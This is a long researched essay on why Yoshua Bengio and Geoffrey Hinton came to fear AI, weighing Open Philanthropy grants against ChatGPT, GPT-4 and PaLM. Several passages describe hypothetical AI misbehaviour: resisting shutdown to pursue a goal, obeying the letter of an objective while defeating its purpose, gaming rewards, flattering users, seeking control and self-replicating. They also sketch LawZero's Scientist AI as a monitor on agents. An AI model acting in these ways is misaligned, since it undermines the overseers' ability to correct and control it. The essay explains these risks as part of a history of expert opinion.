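In November 2021 Mila received another $237,931 for research on whether an AI could be conscious and whether people would owe it moral consideration, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Montreal $210,552 for the same project, which Bostrom's institute at Oxford joined. The grants paid for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. The 2017 grant had instead concerned the danger that AI might pose to people.

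Open Philanthropy's listing under Mila's old name has only the 2017 and 2021 grants. Naik reads the later one as a sign that the funder was still satisfied, while noting that it was much smaller and narrower. That seems right, because a funder that regretted the first grant would have been unlikely to make another, but the 2021 grant doesn't look like a renewal of the safety programme. Perhaps Mila and the funder never reached the understanding that the funder had hoped for, or perhaps Mila had enough money from elsewhere by then.

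Open Philanthropy later recommended another large safety grant, of $2 million over two years, for Mila's research. That was about $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 under the 2017 grant. Naik's list, which has entries up to 2023, doesn't include it, so it probably came after Bengio had begun to warn about AI in public. If so, Open Philanthropy was funding someone who was already worried, as it had done with Russell.

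Open Philanthropy also gave Mila a smaller grant of $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI, led by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The workshop was to bring together experts on AI and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Naik dates the grant to 2023 but doesn't give the month, so it may have paid for conversations at Mila while Bengio was changing his mind, or only afterwards.

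Judging by his own account of these years, the 2017 grant seems to have mattered less to Bengio than to its funder. In his August 2023 essay, he describes working on attention, the technique behind today's language models, and on applications in drug discovery and climate change. His main programme was to give deep learning "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning rather than quick pattern recognition. He doesn't mention the grant. He says he thought it was good that "some people studied AI safety" but was content to stay on his own course.

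That is a surprising way to describe a period in which his own group had money to study AI safety. Most likely, his students and co-investigators did much of the safety work while he concentrated on reasoning. Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to reach the students, so the grant may have served its purpose at Mila without changing what Bengio believed about catastrophe. If so, the grant was not a failure, but it did not cause his later warnings either.

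### Reading Russell in draft

*Human Compatible* came out in 2019, about halfway through the grant, and Bengio read and evaluated it before publication. He told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier, if asked whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Russell's book, which makes a case against fixed objectives, largely argues against that answer. After reading it, Bengio began to see that the problem "is not so easy".

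In his essay, Bengio says he understood the arguments about misalignment "intellectually" but still believed that AI research was, on balance, good for science and society. He thought it needed some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He considered existential risk worth some attention but expected it to become relevant "only in a distant future".

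He gives several reasons for this, and most of them depend on his estimate of when AI would reach human level, which he thought was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that human-level AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms in advance.

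The point about unknown designs is the best of these. If nobody knows what a future machine will look like, early safety work may be wasted, so Bengio could accept Russell's account of the danger and still leave the problem to a later generation. Russell would have disagreed, since his argument about objectives applies to any sufficiently capable optimiser, however engineers build it. He had also argued since 2013 that a few decades' warning of something enormous is a reason to start preparing.

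They differed mainly over when the danger would arrive, and a book about objectives could do little to settle that, though evidence about the speed of progress could. Bengio was also working on the ability he thought machines lacked, so he had some reason to think he would see the danger coming.

Philanthropy deserves only a little of the credit for the book's effect on Bengio. He describes taking from it the warning, which Russell had published before he received any safety funding. Russell worked out the remedy with colleagues at the centre that Open Philanthropy paid for, but Bengio doesn't say that the remedy influenced him at the time. The grants may have improved the book without much changing what Bengio learned from it.

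### Had he already changed his mind?

The evidence from 2017 and 2023 is not quite consistent. In 2017 a commenter saw a large change of mind in Bengio, and Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours" and said he was excited to take part in its funding. Mila staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before it went online, so the institute could have objected to this description. In 2023, however, Bengio described himself as having looked the other way until that winter.

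Bengio's account of his earlier complacency is more credible because it reflects badly on him. He had a motive to play that complacency down, and he could truthfully have said that his group had accepted $1.6 million for safety research six years earlier, which would have made him look far-sighted. He may still have exaggerated it, since people who change their minds often make the old view sound simpler than it was because the contrast makes a better story.

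The 2017 observers may also have heard what they hoped to hear. A professor talking to a potential funder has reason to stress agreement, and a funder announcing a grant has reason to describe its grantee as like-minded. Money was probably not Bengio's main motive, though, since he ran a well-funded laboratory and named a fairly modest sum.

More probably, the observers noticed a real change in his attitude to safety research and mistook it for a change in his estimate of the danger. Between 2014 and 2017 he went from dismissing the subject to thinking it deserved study and agreeing to host some of this research. He could do that without believing that AI might soon kill people. Even the overlap with Open Philanthropy had limits, since the funder also hoped for "a greater degree of mutual understanding" about his research by 2020.

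Bengio's public work in the following years supports this reading. His discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018. From 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. He was willing to talk about the harms of AI, and he had places to do it. He could have raised the risk of extinction there even if the subject was taboo, so his silence probably means that he wasn't very worried about it.

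His earlier contacts did influence him. He told Obsolete that when his timeline changed, the conclusion followed "like, one plus one equals two", because he already accepted that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. Someone who didn't accept that could have seen the same progress and still assumed that engineers would build machines to do what people want. Bengio might soon have come to accept it anyway, since he read more about AI safety in 2023. Russell's book and the years of argument with Krueger may therefore have brought his conclusion forward by only a few months, or they may have determined what he concluded from the new systems.

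## Bengio in 2023: what ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

By the autumn of 2022 Bengio had already argued with Krueger, accepted a donor's money for safety research and read Russell's book, but he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. By the following spring he had cut that estimate to between 5 and 20 years and signed a letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems. His August 2023 essay describes the steps in order, so a reader can see which depended on the new systems and which may have depended on people he knew.

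### From hunting for failures to a shorter timeline

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes. He found odd cases in which it produced incoherent text. Initially he took them to show that it was still far from the system 2 reasoning his own research was trying to give machines, which fit the view he already held.

Within a month or two, Bengio had grown more and more impressed. He decided that the best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people chatting with it by text can't reliably tell it from a person. He had not expected this. ChatGPT still made up facts and contradicted itself, but in most cases it could produce "the appearance of reasoning".

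GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and Bengio saw clear progress on system 2 abilities. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this without fundamentally changing the design, mostly by using more computing power and training for longer or on better data. If he was right, further progress in reasoning would be easier to forecast, because a company can buy more computing power next year, while nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea.

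He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. In July he told American senators that his old range had been a few decades to a century and his new one was a few years to a couple of decades (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). That autumn he agreed when his interviewer at Obsolete summarised the change as a move from 20–100 years to 5–20.

Bengio's old range is less reliable than his new one, because it varies between these accounts and he gave all of them after he had abandoned it. The change is large in every account, though. In the Obsolete summary, the old range starts where the new one ends.

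He told the senators that the short end of the new range, five years, was particularly worrying because scientists, regulators and international bodies would most likely need much longer than that to deal with the threats.

TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT but needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to what it implied. In the essay, he describes his concern as growing gradually over the same months. That is still very fast for someone who had known the arguments for a decade, and the change closely followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

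### Why the shock was larger for him than for an outsider

Like people outside the field who tried ChatGPT in December 2022, Bengio learned that a machine could write fluent answers, but he also had a theory about what such a machine still lacked. He had argued in his papers that deep learning needed extra ingredients before it could reason deliberately, and he had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply them. His last blog post before the one explaining why he signed the pause letter was called *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*.

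GPT-4 reasoned better even though it lacked the ingredients Bengio had thought necessary, which suggested that the gap was smaller than he had argued. His own project suggested that somebody might soon close the rest of it. He told the senators that his work led him to believe researchers "could be close to a breakthrough on these missing pieces".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2021 Bengio had expected machines to need 20 years to master language and another 20 to learn to reason. If machines master language at once and his own research suggests that reasoning could take 5 or 10 years, his estimate falls from 40 years to 5 or 10. An outsider with no opinion about how long reasoning will take learns only that machines have mastered language, and can reasonably suppose that the rest is still far off.

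Other people mostly couldn't see this evidence, which makes it hard to compare Bengio with colleagues who used the same chatbots and stayed calm. Few of them had spent two years on a method that they thought might supply the missing piece. Researchers tend to overrate their own projects, so Bengio's estimated timeline may have been too short. But his belief in the project could affect his concern whether or not that belief was justified.

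His research had also helped create the danger. He described his work up to then as racing to close the gap between the best AI and human intelligence, and wondered whether that fit his values. He told TIME it was as if someone who thought he had been acting well all his life learned that he had been building a bomb. Bengio had stronger evidence than an outsider but also a stronger motive to ignore it, because taking it seriously meant reconsidering his career. By his own account, he had ignored that evidence for years.

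### "One plus one equals two"

Explaining the change, Bengio told Obsolete that once his timeline shortened, "one plus one equals two". The first "one" is an unsolved control problem, which he had begun to see when he read Russell's book in 2019, and the second is a short timeline.

Neither is very alarming alone. After 2019 Bengio had only the first and carried on as before, and someone who has only the second can expect benefits such as new medicines.

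Causes that combine like this are complements, meaning that each has a bigger effect when the other is present. As an invented example, suppose a person's worry about losing control of AI equals the chance that human-level AI arrives within 20 years multiplied by the chance that nobody can control it when it does. If both chances start at 10%, the worry is 1%. If a book raises the second chance to 60%, the worry becomes 6%. If a chatbot raises the first to 80% for someone who never read the book, it becomes 8%. With both changes it becomes 48%. The book alone adds 5 points and the chatbot alone adds 7, but together they add 47, so most of the increase depends on having both.

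The order also affects what a person credits for the change. Someone who read the book first goes from 6% to 48% on seeing the chatbot, and will naturally credit the chatbot. If he had seen the chatbot first, he would have gone from 8% to 48% while reading, and might have credited the book. Bengio read Russell more than three years before ChatGPT, so he would stress the systems even if the book mattered just as much.

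Bengio told the senators that Yann LeCun, too, now thought human-level AI might be a few years to a couple of decades away, and that they agreed machines still lacked some aspects of reasoning. Yet the month before, LeCun had called the fear of AI threatening humanity ridiculous. If Bengio described LeCun's estimate correctly, a shorter timeline was not enough by itself to alarm an expert. LeCun might have put the range differently, though.

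Bengio's explanation for his colleagues' calm also treats the two causes as working together. He told Obsolete that most machine-learning researchers were still uncomfortable with the question, partly because "you really have to read about the topic" before the risks make sense. This explanation is flattering to people who have done the reading, and some well-read researchers disagree with him. But his own history shows that reading alone wasn't enough, since he had read Russell and carried on as before.

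### Where the sum is too simple

The August essay gives a slightly different order of events from the interview. In the essay, Bengio shortens his timeline, signs the pause letter and starts reading more about AI safety, and only then describes reaching the "critically important conclusion" that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. In the interview, he seems to have been aware of the control problem since 2019.

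The two accounts fit together if Russell taught Bengio that control was difficult and his reading in 2023 persuaded him that nobody had solved it. Before then he could assume that specialists were making progress. This would also mean that the chatbots, besides completing an argument he had half worked out, led him back to the literature, and what he found there worried him more. Philanthropy had helped pay for some of that literature, so it probably had some influence at this point, though Bengio doesn't name what he read.

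Bengio also had a reason for alarm that didn't depend on Russell's argument. He told Obsolete that he had realised, more recently, that somebody could take a recipe for safe AI and apply it unsafely, either from malice or because they wanted machines with interests of their own. He said "you don't even need all the complicated arguments" about alignment to see this danger. It requires only a short timeline and an ordinary view of human nature. Someone who had never met an effective altruist could have reached this fear in 2023, and it is the one Bengio emphasised first.

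Bengio may not have learned about the control problem entirely from others. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation with which Krueger once worked, that he already knew neural networks were "by construction, very difficult to control", especially when engineers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results it gets. He could have known this from his own research. But he already understood neural networks in 2015, when he told his students that people who worried about AI read too much science fiction. Russell and Krueger showed him what followed from that knowledge.

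So the remark shows that the new systems and the argument about control were complements. Philanthropy was a complement only to the extent that Bengio knew the argument because of it, and that extent is modest, given how early Russell and Krueger had begun to worry.

### A letter he would not have signed in 2022

Bengio signed the pause letter about two weeks after GPT-4's release and soon afterwards explained why in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion.

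This is some of the best evidence in his case because it compares him at two dates. In the spring of 2022 Bengio already had his history with Krueger, the 2017 grant and three years to think about Russell's book, yet by his own judgement he probably would not have signed then. He also wrote this within weeks of signing, before he had told the story many times or had a safety organisation of his own to promote.

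The comparison is imperfect because more than the technology changed that year. Bengio also thought ChatGPT had greatly intensified commercial competition, so that firms might rush to build giant systems and abandon the openness they had developed over the previous decade. The new systems caused that increase in competition, but his worry was about corporate behaviour, and he could have had it without revising his timeline.

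More surprisingly, the fear of losing control to a machine plays a small part in his explanation. When asked why he signed the letter, he wrote about machines that can pass for people, political manipulation, and the concentration of power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He mentioned AI systems that cause harm despite their programmers' objectives, but as a longer-term risk that was hard to predict and deserved study. He pointed out that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he said would be "technically wrong". He thought the likely danger was what malicious or careless people could do with such tools and their successors in the coming years.

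He also kept his distance from effective altruists' ideas in comments published by April 2023. Asked why he had signed alongside people with opposing political positions, he said that he was not aligned with much of the writing on existential risk. He named "long-termism", the view, popular among effective altruists, that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. He argued that risks become more uncertain the further away they are, and that harm to people alive today should not be pushed aside.

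Two months later he signed the extinction statement, and in July he told senators that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". He described an AI system that concludes that, to achieve its goal, it must not be turned off, which is Russell's argument about off switches. He compared specifying a goal to writing a contract. Party A can't list every circumstance in advance, so Party B can obey the letter of the contract and defeat its purpose, and a misaligned AI would do the same without correcting itself.

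Bengio's view therefore changed between the spring letter and the summer testimony, although no new model as striking as GPT-4 came out in those months. He names some of the influences. He read about AI safety and listened to Hinton's May talk in Cambridge on the advantages of digital minds, which he credits with explaining why human-level machines would quickly become superhuman. He also saw AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent able to act on the internet. He told the senators that he had spent the previous few months discussing the scenarios with many fellow researchers.

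Most of these are arguments and conversations. If outreach influenced Bengio in 2023, it most likely did so at this stage, after the systems had alarmed him and while he was working out what to be alarmed about. Signing a public warning may also have influenced him. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that people who publicly commit to the view that everything will be fine find it hard to back out, because they want to feel good about what they have said. The same applies to someone who has just signed a warning. Bengio had taken a side in public before he finished reading, so the case for worry could have looked a little stronger to him than it was.

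There is some evidence against that suspicion. Bengio published a list of questions and answers on catastrophic risk in June, and wrote that he wanted to clarify the arguments first for himself, "because I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He may have been less open-minded than he believed, but he did look for opposing arguments.

### Colleagues, a grandchild and a later retelling

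Bengio thanks fifteen people at the end of the August essay but does not say what each of them did. They include Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who both work on AI safety and later co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and Russell (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Bengio was therefore in contact with worried specialists while he was writing about his change of mind, and some of them probably helped him find his way through the literature.

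The thanks are weak evidence, since people routinely thank colleagues for comments on a draft, and a professor who has become interested in safety will naturally show his draft to people who know about it. They show that he was in contact with these people by August, five months after the letter. If Krueger's influence had been enough by itself, it should have worked when he was Bengio's student and was sending him long emails.

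Bengio also told TIME that he and Hinton "came to the same conclusion, or very similar conclusions, without talking to each other". This can be true only of the early months, since Bengio later borrowed from Hinton's Cambridge talk. If it is right, neither recruited the other, and a shared influence better explains their agreement. The new systems are the obvious candidate, though both men also had decades of experience with neural networks and access to the same published arguments.

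Bengio's grandchild is harder to reconcile with a simple account in which evidence changed his mind. Bengio writes in the essay that his 20-month-old grandchild is very present in his thoughts, and that he can't ignore his empathy for him and for the many others whose lives may be at stake. The child was born around the end of 2021, roughly a year before ChatGPT, so his birth doesn't explain why Bengio's view changed when it did. But it may explain why the new timeline affected Bengio so strongly. If human-level AI is 5 to 20 years away, the boy will be between 6 and 21 when it arrives, whereas AI a century away would hardly concern him.

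In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 16 April 2026, Bengio focused on emotion. He said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger lay far in the future. When the host, Wiblin, reminded him that he had called such worries ridiculous in 2019, Bengio thought he had probably meant the *Terminator* scenario. He said he had known the arguments for more than a decade, but he was working to make AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He denied that money was the reason.

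Bengio said that for most people, reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion that makes them do the wrong thing, and that they need another emotion to counter it. For him, that emotion was love of his children. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer hide from himself the possibility that the world was on track for something terrible, and he couldn't live with carrying on as before.

Unlike the 2023 account, this one leaves out GPT-4 and its progress on reasoning, as well as Bengio's own work on the gap, which did much to shorten his timeline. People simplify stories they tell often, so the earlier account, which includes the intermediate steps and his embarrassing search for failures, is the better guide to what happened in which month.

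Bengio's 2023 and 2026 accounts differ on what the chatbots changed. In the 2023 account, he honestly believed that human-level AI was far away, and new evidence corrected him. In the 2026 account, the long timeline was at least partly an excuse, which ChatGPT removed. The difference affects whether he could have been persuaded earlier. If he simply lacked evidence, nobody could have changed his mind much earlier by argument. If he was avoiding the subject, a better or more personal argument might have reached him before 2022, and outreach fell short partly because it appealed to his reason. Bengio's own words support a mixture of the two. He writes in the essay of "somehow looking the other way", but also gives serious reasons for thinking that human-level AI was distant, and those reasons were common among his colleagues.

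Bengio's love for his children can't have been the whole cause, because he presumably loved them in 2019 too. More likely, it made him act on a conclusion he might otherwise have put aside. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped for a while that someone would reassure him, but that the people he talked to who thought it would be fine didn't convince him. This part of his later account matches what he wrote in June 2023, which makes it more credible.

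Bengio had good reason to tell 80,000 Hours that effective altruism had persuaded him. The organisation came out of that movement, its audience includes donors, and in the same interview he appealed for money and staff for his own safety organisation. Instead, he said that he had met the arguments through Krueger and Russell but had not given them much thought, and he credited ChatGPT and his family. People giving this kind of testimony usually understate the influence of philanthropy, but Bengio had an incentive to overstate it, which makes it significant that he did not credit the movement.

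By then he was also reluctant to estimate the risk. Wiblin recalled that Bengio had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023. Bengio didn't dispute this but declined to give a new figure because, he said, nobody has the scientific data to calculate one. He said the probability might be small or large, but was "way too high" for him either way.

### The money that came afterwards

Philanthropists have given Bengio's safety work far more since 2023 than they did before. Besides Open Philanthropy's later $2 million for Mila, they have funded LawZero, a nonprofit developed inside Mila that he launched in June 2025. LawZero (2025) listed its early donors as the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Bloomberg reported in *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025)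 that LawZero opened with $30 million and more than 15 researchers, and that the Schmidt contribution came from one of the charities of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

In January 2026 Fortune (2026) listed the Gates Foundation among LawZero's backers, along with Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. In April Wiblin put LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million. The largest commitment came in September, when LawZero (2026) announced that the governments of Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the money would pay for more researchers, computing power in Canada and an office in Berlin.

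LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, follows from what Bengio came to fear in 2023. Companies first train a chatbot to predict what a person would write next, which he thinks can teach it human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to please people or to get the reward in some unintended way. Bengio wants to train a system to estimate whether statements are true instead. Engineers would label the training data so that the system distinguishes verified facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, from things that people merely said. If many people write that the earth is flat, the system should conclude that they hold a false belief.

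Such a system could act as a check on other AI. Before an agent takes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the agent's operators can block the action if that probability is too high. Bengio hopes to build agents on the same principles later. Wiblin notes that critics doubt the guarantees would hold as well in practice, and that frontier models may advance so fast that the project comes too late to matter.

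None of this money can explain why Bengio changed his mind, since the change came first. He signed the letter in March 2023, testified in July, and told TIME in August that he meant to move his research towards safety. After explaining the pause letter on his blog, he was already asking in the title of his next post whether "AI scientists" could be safe and useful. He calls LawZero the result of a scientific direction he took in 2023, and its first donors were announced almost two years after the testimony. Even if Open Philanthropy's $2 million is older than it appears, a larger grant to Mila in 2017 had not made him worried.

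Bengio's institute was already well funded, and his early statements did not sound like an appeal to donors interested in AI risk, since he made a point of disowning long-termism. Both facts count against the idea that he expected money from those donors. The suspicion is still reasonable, because researchers do move towards subjects that donors like, and by 2023 it was well known that wealthy people would pay for work on AI risk.

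The later funding does affect how to read what he has said since. He now leads an organisation that depends on people who share his fears, so he would have something to lose by deciding that those fears were exaggerated. The money also let him do more than warn. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been extremely anxious at first about his children and grandchild, and that deciding to do something about the problem rescued him from that anxiety. He would probably have made that decision without donors, but with fewer people to work alongside him.

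## Geoffrey Hinton: PaLM, digital computation and the decision to leave Google

Bengio credits a student and a book as well as the chatbots for his change of mind, while Hinton gives two reasons for his, both from his time at Google. The company's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. His own research on low-power computers also convinced him that digital machines can pool what they learn in a way that brains can't. He gave the same reasons in a Toronto lecture in October 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

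Hinton's reaction to PaLM explaining a joke is a clear case of a capability shock. His research is harder to classify because he reached his conclusion by comparing kinds of hardware. Neither reason involves a donor, but Hinton does mention other people when he explains why he went public.

### What he believed in 2015

Hinton met Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the case for AI risk, almost eight years before leaving Google. In 2015 both spoke at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton gave the keynote. Raffi Khatchadourian, who was writing a profile of Bostrom, heard them talking as the meeting was ending and described the conversation in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

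Hinton did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained to the audience that people think either that controlling AI is hopeless or that the problem will solve itself, and that both views excuse everyone from making an effort now. Hinton was probably placing himself in the first group. He told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

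Khatchadourian then asked him whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, he said, but otherwise there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He still used the example in May 2023, telling The Spectator that a mother and baby were the only such case he knew of (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*).

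So Hinton had the core of the control argument by 2015, and what changed later was his timeline. He told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He told the New York Times that he had once thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. The old ranges differ a little, as Bengio's do, but the remark about 2070 is a check on Hinton's memory because he made it before he changed his mind. In 2023 that date was 47 years away, which fits both ranges.

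Hinton had worried before about what people would do with AI, mostly that they would build autonomous weapons or spread fake news. He told Lazarus that he had "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman (2023) writes that when Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its murderous AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising. Hinton thought his project might come to fruition a century later, after his death.

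### The joke

PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and Hinton told Lazarus, "That shocked me." By one account, he had just made the joke up (Analytics Vidhya's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*, summarising a WIRED interview). This matters because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen explanations of famous jokes, but to explain a new one it has to work out what the listener expects and how the punchline upsets that expectation.

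He later tried something similar on ChatGPT. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and he had replied, "Fox News is an oxy moron." ChatGPT told him the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Rothman reports that Hinton was astonished, although the model had needed a hint to find the second pun.

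A few jokes are weak evidence for so large a conclusion. Hinton doesn't say how many he tried or how often the models failed, whereas Bengio began by collecting failures. But Hinton also had a theory that made the successes more meaningful to him. Critics call these systems glorified autocomplete because engineers train them to predict the next word. Hinton replies that predicting the next word really well requires understanding the text. For instance, it's easier to continue a sentence about a glass falling on a stone floor if you know what happens to glass. The theory doesn't prove that a model understands everything it can predict, since some words are easy to guess from the ones around them, but explaining a new joke takes more than that kind of guessing.

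Hinton was also in a better position than most academics to see such things early. He told Lazarus that Google had had chatbots for "quite a long time" before competition forced it to release one. But working at Google can't have been enough to cause alarm, since François Chollet worked there too and criticized the talk of extinction.

### Why digital copies can outlearn a brain

In his last few years at Google, Hinton was trying to make AI hardware more like the brain. A neural network's knowledge lies in its *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. A digital computer stores each weight as a number and does exact arithmetic with it, which takes a lot of energy. An analog chip can instead store a weight as the conductance of a component, which is how easily it conducts electricity. Applying a voltage of 2 to a component with a conductance of 3 produces a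 current of 6, so the current is the product of the two numbers. Hinton hoped that such chips could cut the power an AI needs from a megawatt to 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses.

The saving has a drawback, because no two analog chips are exactly alike. Each one learns to exploit its own quirks, so its weights would be useless on another chip, and its knowledge disappears when it breaks. Hinton called this "mortal computing". New chips "would have to go to school," he told Rothman, because the only way to pass the knowledge on is for a new chip to imitate the old one's answers.

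Pupils learn slowly from teachers because each answer carries little information. A *bit* is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a teacher tells a pupil which of 1,024 equally likely painters made a picture, the pupil learns 10 bits, because ten such questions are enough to identify the painter. The pupil learns more if the teacher says that the picture is a Titian but looks a good deal like a Raphael. Hinton had developed a similar method for digital networks, called distillation, in which one network gives another the probabilities of many possible answers as well as the correct one. Even with this extra information, the pupil needs a great many pictures.

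Identical copies of a model running on digital computers can share what they learn. Suppose two copies start with the same weights, and one weight is 0.50. The first copy reads medical papers and calculates that the weight should rise by 0.04. The second reads court judgments and calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The copies average the two changes, so both raise the weight by 0.01 to 0.51. After they do the same for every other weight, the copies are identical again, and each has learned from text it never read. If both read the same amount, this step gives the same result as a single machine reading all the text. A thousand copies can therefore read a thousand times as much in the same time.

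Copying a model's weights transfers information much faster than speech, which Bengio puts at about 39 bits a second. A hypothetical but plausibly sized model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each would contain 1.6 trillion bits. A person speaking nonstop at 39 bits a second would need about 1,300 years to convey that much, while a network connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would need less than three minutes.

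This comparison overstates the machines' advantage. Many of the bits in a model's weights are redundant or noise, and listeners learn more from a sentence than its bit count indicates because they already know most of the background. But even if only one bit in a thousand matters, conveying those bits by speech would take about 16 months, while sending the whole model would take three minutes.

Hinton described another advantage of digital machines in the abstract of a lecture he gave in Cambridge that May (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). They can use *backpropagation*, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. He wrote that it scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that big digital systems are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge"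 than brains, and that they could soon surpass human intelligence by a wide margin.

### What the argument leaves open

Engineers could copy weights between digital computers throughout Hinton's career, but this alarmed him only in 2023. Part of the reason is that, as he told Lazarus, he had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that "brains were better" and that computer models were feeble attempts to mimic them. If that were true, making a network more brainlike would improve it, and the ease of copying a digital network would be a minor convenience.

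PaLM and its successors gave Hinton reason to doubt that brains learn better than digital models. In the talk that Brown covered, he said that language models have far fewer connections than a brain, yet hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. PaLM's ability to explain jokes persuaded him that the models could also use some of that knowledge. He was worried both by what the models could do and by how copies could share what they learn through their weights. These two reasons probably depend on each other, since each is less frightening without the other.

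Yann LeCun, who once worked with Hinton, made a good objection to the idea that digital learning is better overall. He told Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while self-driving cars have needed hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training. People seem to learn far more from each hour of experience. Digital copies can make up for some of that by sharing what they learn. If 10,000 copies each drive for twenty hours, they collect nearly 23 years of driving, but they also need 10,000 cars. The advantage Hinton describes is greatest where experience is easy to collect, as with text, and smaller in the physical world.

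The argument also doesn't establish what the machines would want. For that, Hinton relied on the idea that control is a useful subgoal, which he explained to Lazarus with another baby. A baby in a highchair drops a spoon, watches its mother pick it up, and drops it again because it is trying to get control of her. He also argued from evolution that if several AI systems exist and one starts making many copies of itself, the one that does this best will crowd out the others, and being nice to people might not help it.

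Hinton made neither argument in his remarks to Khatchadourian in 2015. He doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but gave no reason why it would try to take over. He may have worked out the rest himself in the following years, or picked it up from others, including Bostrom, whom he had met.

### From a shorter timeline to a fear

Hinton recorded the CBS interview at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). GPT-4 came out about two weeks later, so it can't have caused the shorter timeline he gave in the interview, although it may have made him more confident in that timeline.

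Hinton sounded only mildly worried. When CBS asked whether he shared the concern that AI smarter than people could be massively dangerous, he said "I do a bit" and began talking about Vladimir Putin. He joked that the chance of extinction was somewhere between nought and 100 percent, then called extinction "not inconceivable". He said his worry was a political system that needs everybody to be sensible.

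Two months later he told Lazarus that there was a "significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, and that he had been unable to sleep for months. Pressed for a number, he said that when there are two alternatives and you understand very little, you should say 50 percent. This is a poor way to estimate a probability, because the answer depends on how you list the alternatives. If you list three (AI kills everyone, AI takes over but spares people, people stay in charge), the same rule puts extinction at 33 percent. His 50 percent reflects ignorance, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

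Hinton's tone may have changed because his fear grew during March and April as he talked to other people who were afraid. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he said that he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023 and started talking to such people around March. Alternatively, he may already have been afraid on 1 March but held back because he still worked at Google. He admitted to Lazarus that working for an organisation brings "inevitable self-censorship". The sleepless months suggest that he was more worried in March than he let CBS see, but both explanations are probably partly true. His colleagues may therefore have influenced both how worried he became and his decision to speak.

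### His links to effective altruism

Hinton's documented links to effective altruism are thin. The oldest is his conversation with Bostrom, whose institute shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. Hinton says he went on ignoring the threat for years afterwards, so meeting the argument's leading advocate doesn't seem to have influenced him much.

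Ilya Sutskever, a former student, is a closer contact. He and Hinton made the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and he later co-founded OpenAI. In May 2023 Hinton told Lazarus that he talked to Sutskever regularly and that Sutskever was "quite concerned" but didn't think OpenAI would solve the problem by stopping its research. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, but it would be a stretch to credit the donor with Sutskever's concern, since he was helping to build the systems and could judge them for himself.

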